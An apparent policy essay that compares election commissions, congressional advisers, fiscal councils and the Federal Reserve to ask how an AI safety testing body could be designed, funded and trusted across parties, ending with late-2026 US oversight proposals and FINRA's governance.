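According to Nketia, consultation declined after the opposition won in 2000 and the commission had shown that it could declare a government beaten. He gave that account while his own party was in opposition, which is when Ghanaian parties value consultation most. But European observers cited in Campion and Jega's *African election management bodies in the era of democratic backsliding* (2023) also thought the committee met too rarely before the 2016 election. Before 2020 opposition parties complained that the commission used the committee only to announce decisions. The parties share the blame, since they turned meetings into political rows and the NDC boycotted some. They took more of their disputes to court, where one side had to lose in public.

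Campion and Jega see little evidence of partisanship in how the commission ran recent elections. The NDC's candidate, John Mahama, accused it of "blatant rigging" when he lost in 2020, then won in 2024 with Mensa still in charge. A neutral commission can evidently run elections well enough for the opposition to win and still have the support of only half the country's politicians at any time.

### India's commission answers its accuser

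The success of India's Election Commission helped persuade African governments to set up their own independent commissions in the 1990s. No party has a seat on India's commission, and Parliament can remove its chief only by the difficult procedure required to remove a Supreme Court judge.

The weak point of India's Election Commission is how its members are appointed. In March 2023 the Supreme Court put the chief justice on the selection committee with the prime minister and the leader of the opposition, until Parliament passed a law on appointments. Parliament's law that December replaced the chief justice with a minister chosen by the prime minister, which gave the government two of the three votes. The opposition leader can still dissent, as Rahul Gandhi did in February 2025 when the committee chose Gyanesh Kumar as chief election commissioner.

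In August 2025 Gandhi accused the commission of colluding with the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) to steal votes. He said he had found more than 100,000 false votes in one state assembly constituency in Bengaluru. Opposition parties were also protesting against a revision of the voters' register in Bihar. The draft register, published a few months before a state election, left off about 6.5 million names. The commission said these people had died, moved away or registered twice.

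Kumar responded by giving Gandhi seven days to support his claims under oath or apologise to the nation. Gandhi did neither. The commission had a reasonable complaint, because parties can check the rolls and file formal objections, but an ultimatum was unlikely to reassure anyone who had voted for Gandhi. The Supreme Court's order was more useful. It required the commission to publish the missing Bihar names with the reasons for each omission, which let others check them. The BJP's alliance won Bihar by a landslide in November, and opposition politicians repeated the accusation.

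### What comparisons across countries add

Kerr and Lührmann (2016) report in *Public Trust in Elections* that earlier cross-national studies found little link between a commission's formal design and public trust in elections. They instead studied actual independence, which they call de facto autonomy, using V-Dem's expert ratings. They combined these ratings with surveys about 47 elections, in which 59,904 people said on a four-point scale how often officials in their country counted votes fairly.

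One extra point of autonomy on V-Dem's scale from 0 to 4 was associated with about 0.33 points more trust, and voting for the winning side with about 0.30 points more. On these estimates, a full extra point of autonomy offsets the effect of losing. The study doesn't show whether autonomy narrows the trust gap between voters who backed winners and losers, which would be the most useful finding here. Kerr and Lührmann leave that question to later research.

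People within a country also agreed with each other more where the commission was more autonomous. This suggests acceptance by both sides, though it may be partly an effect of the scale, because answers can't vary much when most people choose the top one.

Trust can also be a bad sign. Each extra point of media freedom, on a scale from 0 to 3, went with 0.43 points less trust, presumably because a free press reports what goes wrong. Rwandans in the survey trusted the count more than Ghanaians or Mexicans did, though Kerr and Lührmann mention Rwanda as a place where blatant manipulation caused no outcry. Kerr and Lührmann suspected that autonomy would matter more where the press was free. The estimated effect of autonomy rises from about 0.17 where the media were least free to 0.42 where they were most free, but the difference could be due to chance.

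Campion and Attahiru Jega, who had run Nigeria's election commission, examined whether the worldwide decline of democracy had weakened Africa's commissions. Expert ratings of electoral authorities in 48 countries showed no significant overall fall between 2012 and 2022. V-Dem's autonomy scores, which covered 51 countries from 2006 to 2022, fell in 23, rose in 24 and hardly moved in four. Scores fell for some of the best commissions, including those of Mauritius (down 1.05 points), Ghana (0.84) and South Africa (0.47).

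A low score doesn't always decide an election. In Zambia in 2021, the commission let the governing party's campaign largely escape restrictions it applied to others, but the opposition still won by a landslide. Campion and Jega don't sort commissions into neutral and party-based ones, so one can't tell from their figures which kind held up better.

Ibrahim cites research by Carolien van Ham and Holly Ann Garnett, who argue that professionals with guaranteed terms have more operational independence than party representatives. Ibrahim thinks Ghana is an awkward case for this view, but the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Professionals may well decide more independently, and parties may still find it easier to accept decisions from a board that includes an ally. The parties accepted Mexico's first council even though it had little independence from them, while Ghana's commission has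 been independent but has had little acceptance from the parties.

A commission's design probably matters most where other safeguards are weak, as Van Ham and Staffan Lindberg argue in *When Guardians Matter Most* (2015). That would explain why several old democracies can leave elections to a ministry without much complaint. But governments can also subvert the design most easily where safeguards are weak.

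### Separating the design from the country

Parties that distrust each other have the most reason to demand seats on the election board, so party-based boards may look bad simply because they are used in the hardest cases. A country with trusted judges can appoint a neutral board, and it would probably have had calmer elections with any board.

Studying a place before and after it changed its board helps with this problem, provided that it can be compared with similar places that didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state replaces judges with party members and trust among the losing party's voters falls from 60% to 45%. In similar states that kept their boards, it falls from 60% to 40% over the same years. The comparison suggests that the change left trust 5 points higher than it would otherwise have been, even though trust fell by 15 points. A study of Wisconsin would need this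 sort of comparison because trust in elections fell among Republicans in many states after 2020. It would also need to include elections that each party lost under each design, since Democrats and Republicans may react differently to losing, whoever sits on the board.

The PRD's exclusion in 2003 is a cleaner test in one way, because the rules stayed the same and only the people in the seats changed. But the PRD helped cause its own exclusion, and a party already inclined to reject results may be more likely to walk out of talks. Mexico's 2023 lottery could have helped show whether councillors' party ties affect their votes, but it filled only four seats, too few for a good test.

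Researchers should measure the gap in trust between winners and losers after each election, rather than average trust. They should also record whether the losing party conceded and whether it later tried to change the board.

### Who would the sides be on an AI board?

Rival parties are the obvious sides in an election, but disputes over AI often divide the parties internally. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although leading Republicans had championed the ban. The US AI centre has defenders in both parties, and the Trump administration has both promised AI companies freedom and restricted what Anthropic may sell abroad.

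A Republican seat on an AI board might therefore go to someone who wants hardly any rules or to someone who wants strict ones, and either way a large part of the party would feel as unrepresented as the PRD did. The party might also change its mind during a seven-year term. Party seats could still be worth having, because parties control the votes that can close the board, but a member's party would be a poor guide to what that member argues for on the board.

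The sides could instead be the companies and the people their products affect. Britain's Health and Safety Commission, created in 1974, had members chosen after consultation with employers' organisations and trade unions. Each side had an organisation that could pick someone and keep to an agreement. AI developers have trade associations, but they compete fiercely, and a developer that publishes its models for anyone to download wants different rules from one that keeps them private. The public has nothing like a union to represent it, and groups worried about jobs, discrimination or catastrophe may not accept one another's nominees.

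Giving developers votes would also let them judge their own products. Mexico and Ghana suggest a compromise. Mexican parties could send representatives to the election council and all its committees, where they could speak but not vote. Ghana's committee worked for some years without any legal power. An AI tester could let parties, developers and critics see its methods in advance and object in writing, while neutral members decided what the results meant. Ghana's experience suggests that the tester would have to keep listening after it became confident of its authority.

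If a legislature chooses party seats, it should decide carefully what happens in a tie. Suppose a testing board has three members from each party. If publishing a report takes four votes, either party can block it, much as either can block an investigation at the FEC. If the report is published unless four members vote to withhold it, blocking it takes votes from both parties. That rule would still work with empty seats, as long as publication didn't require a quorum, because three remaining members could not cast the four votes needed to withhold a report. It would work less well for a board that decides whether a company may release a model, since both delay and release can do harm.

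## Does good work protect a body or win the trust of both sides?

A rule that makes a report hard to block helps only if the body survives publishing it and people on both sides believe it. In Carpenter's theory, a reputation for useful work protects an agency, so good reports ought to help a body survive and win trust from both sides. But the foresters and postal officials Carpenter studied ran services that people would have missed, while most AI safety institutes can only publish what they find. Legislative advisers, budget watchdogs and statistical offices are in the same position as the institutes, so they are a fairer test of the theory.

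### Two advisers to the same Congress

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974. Both employed experts, worked for Congress and avoided telling members how to vote. Congress closed the OTA in 1995, but the CBO still operates.

The OTA had a good reputation. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other studies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, judged the OTA's quality control about as careful as that of its sister agencies, but accused some of its staff of bias against President Reagan's missile defence plan. By 1991 members of both parties considered the office "highly credible", according to a joint project of a conservative and a centrist think tank, quoted in Cato Unbound's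 *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019).

Good work did not save the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). At a House hearing in April 1995, described by Graves and Schuman (2020) in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, David Mason of the Heritage Foundation said that the OTA did "good work and useful work" and that Congress should abolish it anyway. Republicans had just won the House on a promise to shrink government, and Mason thought they would have more moral authority to cut other agencies if they started with one of Congress's own. Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee that cut the OTA's funding, also admitted that it had "done a good job". Graves and Schuman think the symbolism of this cut mattered far more than the old grievance over missile defence or the suspicion that OTA staff leaned left.

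The OTA's defenders tried to show that it paid for itself. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, credited one of its studies of computer purchases with saving $368 million, enough to cover the office's $22 million budget for more than 16 years. It is hard to know how much of that Congress would have saved without the study. Advisers always have this problem, because most of the credit for a good decision goes to whoever makes it. The vote was not purely partisan either, as Harry Reid, a Democratic senator, called the OTA "a luxury".

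The CBO is harder to do without because its work is part of how Congress passes laws. It estimates what a bill will cost, usually after a committee approves it and before the full chamber votes. Budget rules, including those that let a party pass some tax and spending bills through the Senate with a simple majority, depend on such estimates. The table compares the two offices.

| | Office of Technology Assessment | Congressional Budget Office |
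|---|---|---|
| Main clients | Committee chairs and a board of 12 legislators, six from each party | Committees and the full membership of both chambers |
| Role in procedure | None, since Congress could vote without a report | Supplies cost estimates that budget rules depend on |
| Speed | About 18 months for a full assessment | Usually in time for a vote |
| Main enemies | Republicans who resented its missile defence work, and members looking for something to cut | Whichever party has a bill that looks expensive |

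The OTA worked for committee chairs, who were an especially unlucky choice of clients. Most members of Congress couldn't request a study, so they had little reason to defend the office. The chairs who could were losing their own staff, as House committee staff shrank by a third between 1994 and 1996. Robert Walker, the Republican chair of the House science committee, complained that OTA reports often arrived well after Congress had made its decision.

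The office's caution may also have hurt it. Its director in the 1980s earned it respect by keeping it out of controversy, but few people will fight hard for an adviser that never takes their side. Still, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Casten (2019), the OTA's bipartisan board built support that "nearly saved it". Legislators from both parties backed a plan to move a smaller version into the Congressional Research Service, but the Librarian of Congress, whose own budget might have suffered, successfully opposed it.

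Two cases can't show which difference mattered most. The OTA was slow and small and had no place in procedure, and any of these might have been enough to get it closed. But the quality of its work seems to have mattered little, since even people who wanted to close it praised that work.

### Attacking the scorekeeper

The CBO has survived without being popular. In 2025 it estimated that President Trump's tax and spending bill would add $2.4 trillion to deficits through 2034. Econbrowser's *First thing we do, let's kill all the beancounters*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Trump called the CBO a "very hostile" organisation run by Democrats. But its director, Phillip Swagel, had worked in George W. Bush's Treasury.

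Republicans had a practical reason to keep him. Washington Monthly (2025) argued that a White House loyalist at the CBO would discredit the party's own numbers. Some Republicans worried about the deficit might then have refused to vote for the bill. This is Ginsburg's insurance argument over a shorter period. The governing party needed a credible scorekeeper that month to persuade its own members, whatever happened at the next election.

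Members who attack the CBO also quote it. In November 2025 Republicans on the House Budget Committee pressed Swagel on the benefits of an independent audit of his office. The committee's summary of that hearing, *Top Moments* (2025), highlighted his confirmation that the new Act would lower health insurance premiums. The following January, members introduced a resolution to remove Swagel and a bill to rename his office the "China Budget Office", both listed in govinfo's *Congressional Budget Office*. In February the CBO estimated that the Act would add $4.7 trillion to deficits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congressional Budget Office*. By July a large group of House Republicans was preparing to meet Swagel while the party worked out how to pay for its next big bill, according to Political Wire's *House Republicans to Huddle with CBO Chief* (2026), which cites Politico.

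But when a watchdog's work has a role in procedure, politicians have a reason to change the procedure. Senate Republicans tried to count the renewal of Trump's expiring tax cuts as costing nothing, which Chip Roy, a Republican in the House, called "fairy dust". The senators left Swagel and his staff alone but changed what the staff's estimates were supposed to measure. A government could likewise leave an AI tester's methods alone and lower the standard for a pass.

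An AI safety institute's reports have no comparable formal role. In Britain and the United States, a developer can release a model, and a department can generally buy it, without waiting for a report. In this respect the institutes are more like the OTA, although the British institute's six-day turnaround on Mythos was much faster than the OTA's 18 months.

### What happened to the work afterwards

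The OTA's staff worked faster as its closure approached. They expected to publish 60 to 65 reports in 1995, compared with about 50 in a normal year, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. After the closure, most of the work stopped. Packard had said that other bodies could take it over, and Congress at first asked the National Academies for more studies, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, began assessing technologies in 2002 and had produced 16 assessments by 2019, about one a year.

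Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so the office still has a mandate, but it has no money or staff. In 2019 the House voted for $6 million to revive it, but the final budget left the money out. The law did not make the office harder to close, because Congress could do so by cutting its funding in the annual vote.

The OTA's successor, a team set up inside the GAO in 2019, has plans to grow from 49 analysts to 140. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) suggested that the team would grow if committees came to rely on it. Making itself useful to committees is a sensible way to build a reputation, but the team's future also depends on who runs the GAO.

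On 16 November 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, to lead the GAO for 15 years. The GAO has repeatedly found that the administration broke the law by withholding money that Congress had approved, and Ueland's office has disputed those findings. The head of the GAO can sue the executive branch over such money, and a court ruling suggests nobody else may be able to (Rosenberg, 2026, *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*). Members of both parties had urged the GAO to sue, but it had not. Senior Democrats accused Senate Republicans of rushing to fill the post before they lose control of Congress in January.

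The GAO's unwelcome findings made the auditor's post more valuable to the White House. Ueland is an experienced budget expert, and a president's nominee sometimes turns out to be independent. But if the Senate confirms a loyal ally, the 15-year term meant to protect the auditor from presidents will protect this president's choice from the next three presidents.

Hungary's parliament created the Fiscal Council in 2008 to check the government's budget forecasts and estimate the cost of bills, and gave it its own analysts. Its first chairman, György Kopits, had been an economist at the International Monetary Fund. In 2010 the council criticised the new Orbán government's budget and its special taxes on selected industries. The government's majority in parliament then removed nearly all of the council's funding, and the analysts lost their jobs.

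The government kept the council's name but appointed new members: the central bank governor, the head of the state audit office and a chairman chosen by the country's president. From 2012 the constitution gave the new council more formal power than the old one, letting it block a budget that failed to reduce high public debt. But without a large staff of its own, it could not produce the detailed forecasts and costings that had made the old council a nuisance to the government.

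The US Bureau of Labor Statistics fared better when it was attacked, at least at first. On 1 August 2025 it reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it lowered its figures for the two previous months by a total of 258,000. Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and said, without evidence, that the numbers were rigged. The Senate had confirmed her by 86 votes to 8 the year before.

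Her deputy took over and the staff kept publishing. In September the bureau announced that employers probably had 911,000 fewer jobs in March 2025 than it had estimated. Publishing that bad news doesn't prove that staff felt free to annoy the president, because most of the period the revision covered fell under Joe Biden.

The bureau's routine probably did more than its reputation to protect its work. Career staff compile the figures by a published method, the commissioner plays no part in the calculation, and everyone knows the release dates in advance. If a monthly jobs report failed to appear, investors would notice that morning. Hungary's council published analyses when it had something to criticise, so the public didn't know when to expect them.

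### Meeting targets doesn't keep an agency open

These cases might all be exceptional, so a larger group is a useful check. British executive agencies, which work under ministers to deliver services such as issuing driving licences, have performance targets, so researchers can test whether the agencies that did well lasted longer. *The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2015) followed these agencies from 1989 to 2012.

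They found that "politics trumps performance". Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than those that met them. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, apparently to make their own mark, and heavy media attention strengthened this tendency. The replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that depended less on money from the government's budget had some protection.

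Targets are a crude measure of good work. Officials can set them low, and an agency may hit all of them while neglecting something important. The study therefore gives good evidence that scoring well on targets doesn't protect an agency, but weaker evidence about whether outstanding work does. Carpenter's successful agencies did outstanding work, but there were only a few of them.

The result can be reconciled with Greasley and Hanretty's finding that a change of party made no difference to the closure of British arm's-length bodies. James and colleagues studied only executive agencies, which are closer to ministers than most arm's-length bodies and usually easier for them to reorganise. Ministers also change much more often than governing parties, and a new minister from the same party may be just as keen to launch something new.

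The findings on executive agencies probably fit Britain's AI Security Institute better, because it is part of a department. At least three technology secretaries have overseen it since 2023, and one of them, Peter Kyle, renamed it. Its fame after the Mythos evaluation could help or hurt it. In Carpenter's account, publicity helps an agency gather supporters, but among the executive agencies it made a previous minister's creation a more tempting target. The effect may depend on whether the minister who inherits the institute can share the credit for it.

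### Trust in the Federal Reserve

A body might win people's trust by doing good work, even if that work can't protect it. The best evidence is about the Federal Reserve, because pollsters have asked Americans about it for decades.

*Partisan Trust in the Federal Reserve* (Binder, Couture and Smit, 2025) uses Gallup polls of nearly 23,000 respondents, taken each April from 2001 to 2023. Throughout, confidence in the Fed's chair was highest among supporters of the president's party. They were about 24 percentage points more likely than independents to express a great deal or a fair amount of confidence, while supporters of the other party were about 4 points more likely. This 20-point gap between the parties was nearly twice the difference associated with a college degree, and from 2020 the gap grew to about 31 points.

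The Fed's own conduct can explain only part of this. In a separate survey, Democrats trusted the Fed less than Republicans did during Trump's first term but more than Republicans did under Biden, even though Jerome Powell was chair under both presidents. Inflation rose sharply in between, which gave everyone a reason to think less of the Fed, but it doesn't explain why Democrats and Republicans changed places.

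Contrary to expectation, Republicans' trust in the Fed did not immediately overtake Democrats' again when Trump returned to office in 2025. Binder and colleagues surveyed 3,145 people, about half just before the January inauguration and half just after. On a scale from 0 to 10, trust in the Fed's ability to stabilise inflation averaged 4.7 before and 5.0 after among Democrats, and 4.1 before and 4.3 after among Republicans. Independents trusted it least.

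It is unclear why the pattern broke. Trump's hostility to Powell might explain it, though his attacks on the Fed in 2019 had no detectable effect on the partisan gap. Binder and colleagues suggest that the inflation of 2021 and 2022 did lasting damage to the Fed's standing among Republicans, or that Republicans became more suspicious of experts after the pandemic. The January survey also used a different question from the older polls, and people had only five days to get used to a new president.

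Later polls suggest the change lasted. In January 2026, YouGov (2026) asked Americans whether they would trust Powell or Trump more to set interest rates. Democrats chose Powell by 76% to 1%, and Republicans chose Trump by 40% to 17%. Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement preferred him by 55% to 7%, but other Republicans preferred Powell by 37% to 20%.

The question is partly about Trump, whose nominee, Kevin Warsh, has since replaced Powell as Fed chair. The Senate confirmed Warsh in May 2026 on a largely party-line vote, according to PBS NewsHour's *Senate confirms Trump pick Warsh as chairman of the Federal Reserve* (2026). If Republicans now trust the Fed more and Democrats trust it less, before Warsh has built much of a record, that would be further evidence that people judge the institution by who appointed its leader.

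### Does each side really think the Fed favours the other?

Kuang, Weber and Xie asked 5,205 Americans in spring 2024 which party the Fed leaned towards (*Perceived Political Bias of the Federal Reserve*, 2024). They reported that 66% of Democratic-leaning respondents thought it favoured Republicans, and 60% of Republican-leaning respondents thought it favoured Democrats.

These figures overstate the public's suspicion of the Fed. At first, about 64% of people said the Fed leaned towards neither party, 21% said it leaned towards the Democrats and 15% said the Republicans. The survey then asked those who had called it neutral which party it was closer to, and the larger figures include these forced answers. Many of the people who gave them had no strong belief that the Fed was biased.

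Some of the suspicion also had little to do with party. When asked to explain their answers, many people said the Fed favoured business, the wealthy or whoever was in office. A body could treat Republicans and Democrats fairly and still not satisfy someone who thinks it serves the rich.

But people who thought the Fed favored the other side trusted it less. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its ability to manage inflation and unemployment 3.1 on average, compared with 4.2 among people who thought it favored their own side. The survey doesn't show whether the perceived bias or the distrust came first. People who dislike the Fed's decisions may conclude that it belongs to their opponents.

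Kuang and colleagues also ran an experiment on where people wanted to get their economic news. Each participant in the main group had a 50% chance of receiving an article from the Fed and a 50% chance of receiving one from either CNN or Fox News. They had $2 and could spend $1 to shift the odds by 10 percentage points, keeping whatever they didn't spend. On average, people who thought the Fed was on their side raised their chance of getting its article to 54.7%, while those who thought it was on the other side raised theirs to 53.5%.

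The difference is tiny, and both groups moved towards the Fed. Many people who suspected it of favouring their opponents still preferred it to a television channel when their own money was at stake. But people who saw the Fed as an opponent changed their inflation forecasts less after reading news from it.

### Can a body talk its way into trust?

If people distrust a body because they misunderstand it, learning the facts about it should increase their trust. Researchers tested this in two experiments in January 2025 and got somewhat different results.

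Binder and colleagues gave randomly chosen groups one of four short messages about the Fed, and none raised trust in it. One, meant to be reassuring, explained how presidents and the Senate choose the Fed's governors and added that Trump had appointed Powell and Biden had reappointed him. It had no effect on trust and made people think the Fed less independent. Another said votes on recent nominees had become more partisan, and it lowered both trust and perceived independence. Two messages about Trump possibly replacing Powell, one of which added that Powell would refuse to resign, made no clear difference.

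Kuang, Weber and Xie (2025), in *Central Bank Communication with the Polarized Public*, tested three more flattering messages on 5,532 people on inauguration day. They surveyed roughly 70% of them again a week later, when the wording should have been less fresh in their minds. The table shows which effects were still clear.

| Message | More people called the Fed neutral | More trust in its ability | More trust that it cares about all Americans | More belief in its independence |
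|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its structure: 14-year terms and members from both parties | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Its aims: jobs and stable prices for everyone | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Its record: inflation down from 9% to about 3% | Yes | No | No | No |

The record is the most direct test of the reputation argument, because it showed people that the Fed had done its job. A week later they were no more likely to have gained trust in its ability to do so. Perhaps they already knew about inflation, or remembered that it had reached 9% in the first place.

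The same message worked better on behaviour. People who read it gave more weight to an article from the Fed when they forecast interest rates and long-term inflation, and the effect was larger than for the other messages. So evidence of good work may make people use a body's findings even if it doesn't make them say they trust it. That might be enough for an AI tester, because a hospital can use a test report to fix a security flaw even if its managers don't trust the testers.

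It's unclear why a message about appointments backfired in one experiment while a message about structure helped in the other. Perhaps naming Trump and Biden reminded people of party politics, while long terms and a mixed committee sounded like protection from it. The results may also differ because the two experiments asked different questions. If the first explanation is right, an AI institute would do better to describe its rules than to list the presidents or ministers who have praised it.

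In the survey by Binder and colleagues, people who knew more about the Fed also trusted it more. Teaching people about the Fed might build trust, but people may also pay more attention to institutions they already respect.

### Why complaints from both sides prove little

Parties complain about findings that hurt them whether or not the findings are fair, so anger from both sides doesn't show that an oversight body is doing good work. Officials under attack like to say that it does. The CBO could make this claim about its 2025 estimates, which both sides used to argue their case, according to Fox Business' *Inside the CBO score that became ammo for both sides*.

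A biased watchdog can draw equal numbers of complaints from both sides. Suppose an impartial watchdog would publish 50 reports criticising the government and 50 criticising the opposition. A biased one suppresses half of the reports about the government, so it publishes 25 and 50. If the government attacks every report that criticises it and the opposition attacks only half, the watchdog receives 25 complaints from each side.

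Complaints from only one side prove just as little. If one party breaks the rules more often, an honest watchdog will criticise it more often. The OTA's critics were mostly Republicans, but Democrats controlled the House, and therefore half the appointments to the office's leadership, from the OTA's founding until 1995. Republicans had reason to suspect the office's choice of subjects even if every report was sound.

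Both sides can also be right. A tester might be too lenient with a company the governing party favours and unfair to a cause the opposition favours. Or it might be bad at its job and annoy everyone by making mistakes that hurt both sides.

### Telling biased work from biased readers

Showing that a body's work is biased takes different evidence from showing that its readers are biased. The simplest way to check the work is to compare its predictions with outcomes. Republicans say that the CBO is too gloomy about growth and tilts against them. Suppose it overstated the cost of each party's bills by an average of 6%. Its method would be faulty but wouldn't favour either party. If it overstated the cost of Republican bills by 9% and Democratic bills by 3%, Republicans would have a case, provided there were enough bills to rule out chance.

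Checking forecasts against outcomes is difficult in practice. Congress often changes a law before anyone can see its full cost, and a recession can throw off a good forecast. There are also few very large bills to check. Some of an AI tester's findings would be easier to check than others. If it says that a model can complete a certain kind of cyberattack, another team can soon test that claim, but a forecast that a model might contribute to a rare disaster could take decades to check.

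Blind marking can detect favouritism without waiting for events. One team runs the tests and saves the model's answers, someone removes any mention of the developer, and a second team scores them. If a company's models score lower when the markers don't know who made them, the original markers were generous to that company. Some models have a recognisable style, so markers will sometimes recognise the developer anyway.

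Neither check would catch a body that does accurate work on a biased selection of subjects. The assessments that the US AI centre has posted since officials halted its public reports may all be correct, but they all concern Chinese models. To see what is missing, outsiders would need a list of every test the centre began, with the date and the name of the model. They could then see whether the choice of subjects or the time taken to publish changed when a new party took office.

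Researchers can test how the name on a report affects readers by changing the name and keeping the text the same. Kuang and colleagues ran this kind of experiment in 2024. People read the same text under the logo of the Fed, CNN or Fox News, or with no logo. The same design would work for AI safety reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of both Republicans and Democrats call an unsigned report fair, but 80% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats do when it carries the US AI centre's name. The name would explain the 35-point gap, since the text is the same.

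If the two groups already disagreed about the unsigned report, its content would be the cause. That wouldn't prove the report biased, because people may dislike a true finding. Researchers would have to combine the survey with blind marking or a repeat of the tests to check for bias.

A survey like this would also be more useful than asking people whether they trust the government to test AI, because many would answer by thinking of the current president or prime minister, as they seem to do with the Fed. Researchers could attribute the same result to a government institute, a private auditor, a university and the developer itself, and record the answers separately for each political party's supporters. They would need to repeat the survey after a change of government, since Republicans who trust a tester more under a Republican president may be responding to the president rather than to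 the tester.

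## Where to place AI oversight, and who should pay for it

A government institute, a private auditor and a university could all publish the same AI safety report, but each would depend on different people for money, access to models and permission to publish, and any of those people could stop the report. By late 2026 Americans were discussing five main ways to arrange AI oversight, and only private auditing was already under way.

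### The proposals in December 2026

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to put the US AI centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, sponsored by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum Congress provided for 2026. It would also rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

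Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to authorise $100 million a year, which would probably be more than the British institute gets. He withdrew it, along with another to remove a cap on how many top technical experts the centre could hire, because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Authorising a sum doesn't guarantee the money, since Congress decides each year how much to provide and can provide nothing.

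There has been no public sign of a floor vote since June. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to start again. They should still find some Republican help. Smalley (2026) reported in November, in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, that seven of the 26 founding members of a House caucus on AI safety are Republicans.

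Senators have discussed going further. Their draft would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws and let the government stop a release. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, favoured some guardrails on the most advanced models, but Trump saw no role for Congress (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

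The second proposal comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July he called for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers under government supervision. Developers would submit their models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. As Nguyen and colleagues describe the plan, participation would be voluntary at first, then required for releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

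Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop. The story, which Claims Journal republished as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), describes a body that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). But the Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, describes one that would report to a Treasury official, so the design may have changed over the summer. Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

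A third design would keep private auditors but stop developers from choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign auditors to developers. The memo came out on 28 September and is still a proposal.

*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, March 2026) describes a privately endowed institute that would employ about fourteen scholars on $12 million a year. Donors couldn't take their money back if they disliked the research. If the institute spent 4% of its endowment each year, it would need $300 million, slightly more than the $280 million trust that funds the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post. The scholars would study questions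 such as whether AI companies' safety policies really restrain the companies, but they wouldn't test models.

Private auditing has moved fastest. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the voluntary safety pact. Each company promised to hire an "independent external auditor" to check its internal controls, and to set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Trump calls the pact "morally binding", but no court could enforce it.

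Some auditing also has a basis in law. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act requires independent assessments in certain circumstances, according to Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, though developers can choose not to sign the code. Since January, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. Gadinis notes that the state registered inspectors in September, but asks what standard they are supposed to apply. Congress could still override many of the state rules for three years under a House draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

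The table compares who would control each arrangement. Several proposals leave this open, so some entries are inferences from how similar bodies work.

| Proposal | Who appoints | Who pays | Who grants access to models | Who could stop a report | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI centre in law | Commerce secretary | Congress, each year | Developers, by agreement | Commerce Department or White House | Congress |
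| Industry-funded standards body | Undecided, though Hassabis wants independent experts | Developers | Developers at first, later compulsory | Its board, or officials who classify the findings | Government, or developers while membership is voluntary |
| Clearinghouse | Government appoints its leaders, who assign auditors | Developers that opt in | Developers that opt in | Undecided | Congress, or developers by opting out |
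| Endowed institute | Its own board | Donors, once | Nobody, as it needs none | Its own board | Its own board |
| Private auditors | Developer | Developer | Developer, unless a law compels it | Developer, by contract | Developer, or a legislature that repeals the duty |

### How FINRA works

FINRA's independence depends on a federal law that requires nearly every firm that buys and sells securities for the public to join it. The AI proposals mostly lack such a requirement. A broker that refuses to give FINRA records can lose its membership and therefore its business. Members' fees provide most of FINRA's budget of more than $1 billion a year.

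FINRA's rules require public governors to outnumber industry governors. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a medium-sized firm and three from large firms. The board fills the public seats itself, and someone who spent a career in finance can qualify if they no longer have close business ties to the industry. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire interests that pull the board away from the public's priorities. A public majority therefore helps only if someone keeps checking who holds those seats.

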